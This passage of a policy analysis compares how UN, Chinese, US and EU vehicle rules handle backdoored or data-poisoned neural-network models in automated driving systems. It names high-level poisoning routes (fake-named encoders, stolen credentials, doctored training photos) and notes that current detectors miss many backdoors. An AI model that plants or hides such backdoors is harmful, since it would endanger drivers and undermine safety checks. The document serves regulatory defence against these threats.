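The second and fourth encoders could both contain a backdoor. The first could be perfectly clean.

### The duties compared

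"Explicit" means the rule states the duty, at least in terms of what the car maker must achieve. "General" means the duty arises only if the car maker or the authority recognizes the risk in a broader assessment. The US column assumes a Level 3 system because the ban on automated-driving software imposes no duties for the driver-assistance version of the recognizer.

| Control | UN 155 and 156 | China's GB 44495 and 44496 | US connected-vehicle rule | EU AI Act, for type-approved cars |
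|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the base model | General | General | Unclear for weights | None directly |
| Assess the supplier's training process | General | General | None, apart from who controls the supplier | None directly |
| Test the weights for backdoors | General | General | None | None directly |
| Sign the update | Explicit for authenticity, method left open | Explicit for authenticity | None | None directly |
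| Release in stages | None | None, but updates need filing | None | None directly |

The entries marked "general" could become real checks without a change in the law. Under Regulation 155, approval authorities must tell one another which methods and minimum levels they use, and must do so again whenever they update them. If one authority began asking for the names of base models, the others would find out and could comment or do the same.

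### The dispute over origin rules

In support of the US rule, the Bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law can compel car makers and suppliers to cooperate with security services. A supplier wouldn't have to break into anything, because it already writes the software and sends the updates. The Bureau also says that a car maker that buys an automated driving system built on neural networks probably doesn't know all the data used to train it, which leaves the system open to poisoned data.

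That argument is stronger for models than for ordinary code because tests can't reliably find a backdoor in a model. The buyer has to rely partly on the developer's honesty, so it is reasonable to ask who could put pressure on the developer. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, rated the 2024 proposal "cyber positive", partly because it focused on high-risk components.

One commenter told the Bureau that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The Bureau agreed that many of the risks lay in the future but said it wanted to act before anyone could exploit them. It also thought the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to the attacker. There is no public case of a backdoored driving model to settle this disagreement.

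The main objection for poisoned models is that an attacker doesn't need a supplier of any particular nationality. The rule wouldn't stop a government that wanted to plant a backdoor from publishing an encoder under an invented name, stealing the password of a respected university group, or uploading doctored photographs for an American supplier to collect. The Bureau declined to judge individual open-source contributors by location and said it would rely on the transparency of open-source software to reveal tampering. That is a fair argument for code, but people can't find tampering in a model's weights by reading them.

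An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose 30% of the encoders that suppliers consider come from companies covered by the ban, and 2% of those are poisoned, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A supplier that chose at random would have a 0.95% chance of getting a poisoned one (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.5%). The ban would lower that chance to 0.5%, which helps but leaves more than half of the risk. If both groups were equally likely to contain poisoned encoders, the ban would not lower the chance at all.

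The rule has also produced results that have little to do with what the software does. Jacobs reports that companies could keep using Chinese software if they transferred its ownership to a non-Chinese company before the March 2026 deadline, and that this set off a wave of restructuring. The transfer prevents the old owner from changing the code later, but anything already hidden in it would remain. Ford has the opposite problem. Its Lincoln Nautilus uses software developed in the United States but installed in China, so Ford needs permission to keep importing the car, as Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, relates from a Reuters report. (Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that opposes the rule, but AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) confirms that Ford applied.)

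Complying can be difficult even for companies that support the aim. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, welcomed the open-source exemption but asked for a simpler definition of the software covered. Jacobs quotes Brandon Barry, founder of the security company Block Harbor, as saying that suppliers don't want to share source code.

Congress may extend the approach. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes proposed legislation with ownership thresholds that could affect car makers based outside China. The legislation would cover more companies but still wouldn't address a poisoned download.

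An origin rule seems most useful against a supplier that keeps access to the car and could send a harmful update years later. It is much less useful against a backdoor in a file that anyone can download. Some commenters asked the Bureau to accept compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 instead of the ban. The Bureau refused to treat the standard as sufficient alone, but said it would consider compliance, along with Regulation 155 and outside audits, when companies apply for permission to use banned software. Those applications may be the stage in the US system where someone is most likely to ask how a model was made.

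### General duties or specific rules for AI models

Regulation 155 is technology-neutral, meaning the car maker must find and manage its risks whatever technology causes them. The best evidence for this approach is that the regulation, drafted in 2020, already covers poisoned models without mentioning them. The approach also lets a car maker concentrate on the models that affect how a car drives.

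A rule specifically requiring a backdoor scan of every model could do harm. Today's detectors miss many backdoors. If a law named one detector, suppliers would have a reason to do no more than pass its scan, and attackers would know which detector to evade. Lawmakers would need years to replace the named detector.

One argument for specific duties is that assessors check mostly documents that the car maker wrote. If its engineers never thought of the encoder as a security risk, the documents won't mention it, and the assessor may not notice the gap. A specific duty to cover the encoder would make that gap hard to overlook. Such a duty would also help a small car maker that can't persuade a large chip vendor to reveal its base models, because the vendor would have to answer every customer that sells cars under the rule.

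A legal duty to disclose base models and report changes, like the contract terms suggested earlier, would remain useful as detection methods change because it doesn't depend on any of them. Testing is better covered by a general duty for now, with guidance that authorities can update as detectors improve. Article 15 of the AI Act names poisoned training data and pre-trained components without prescribing a particular test, and the Commission could use similar wording in a vehicle rule.
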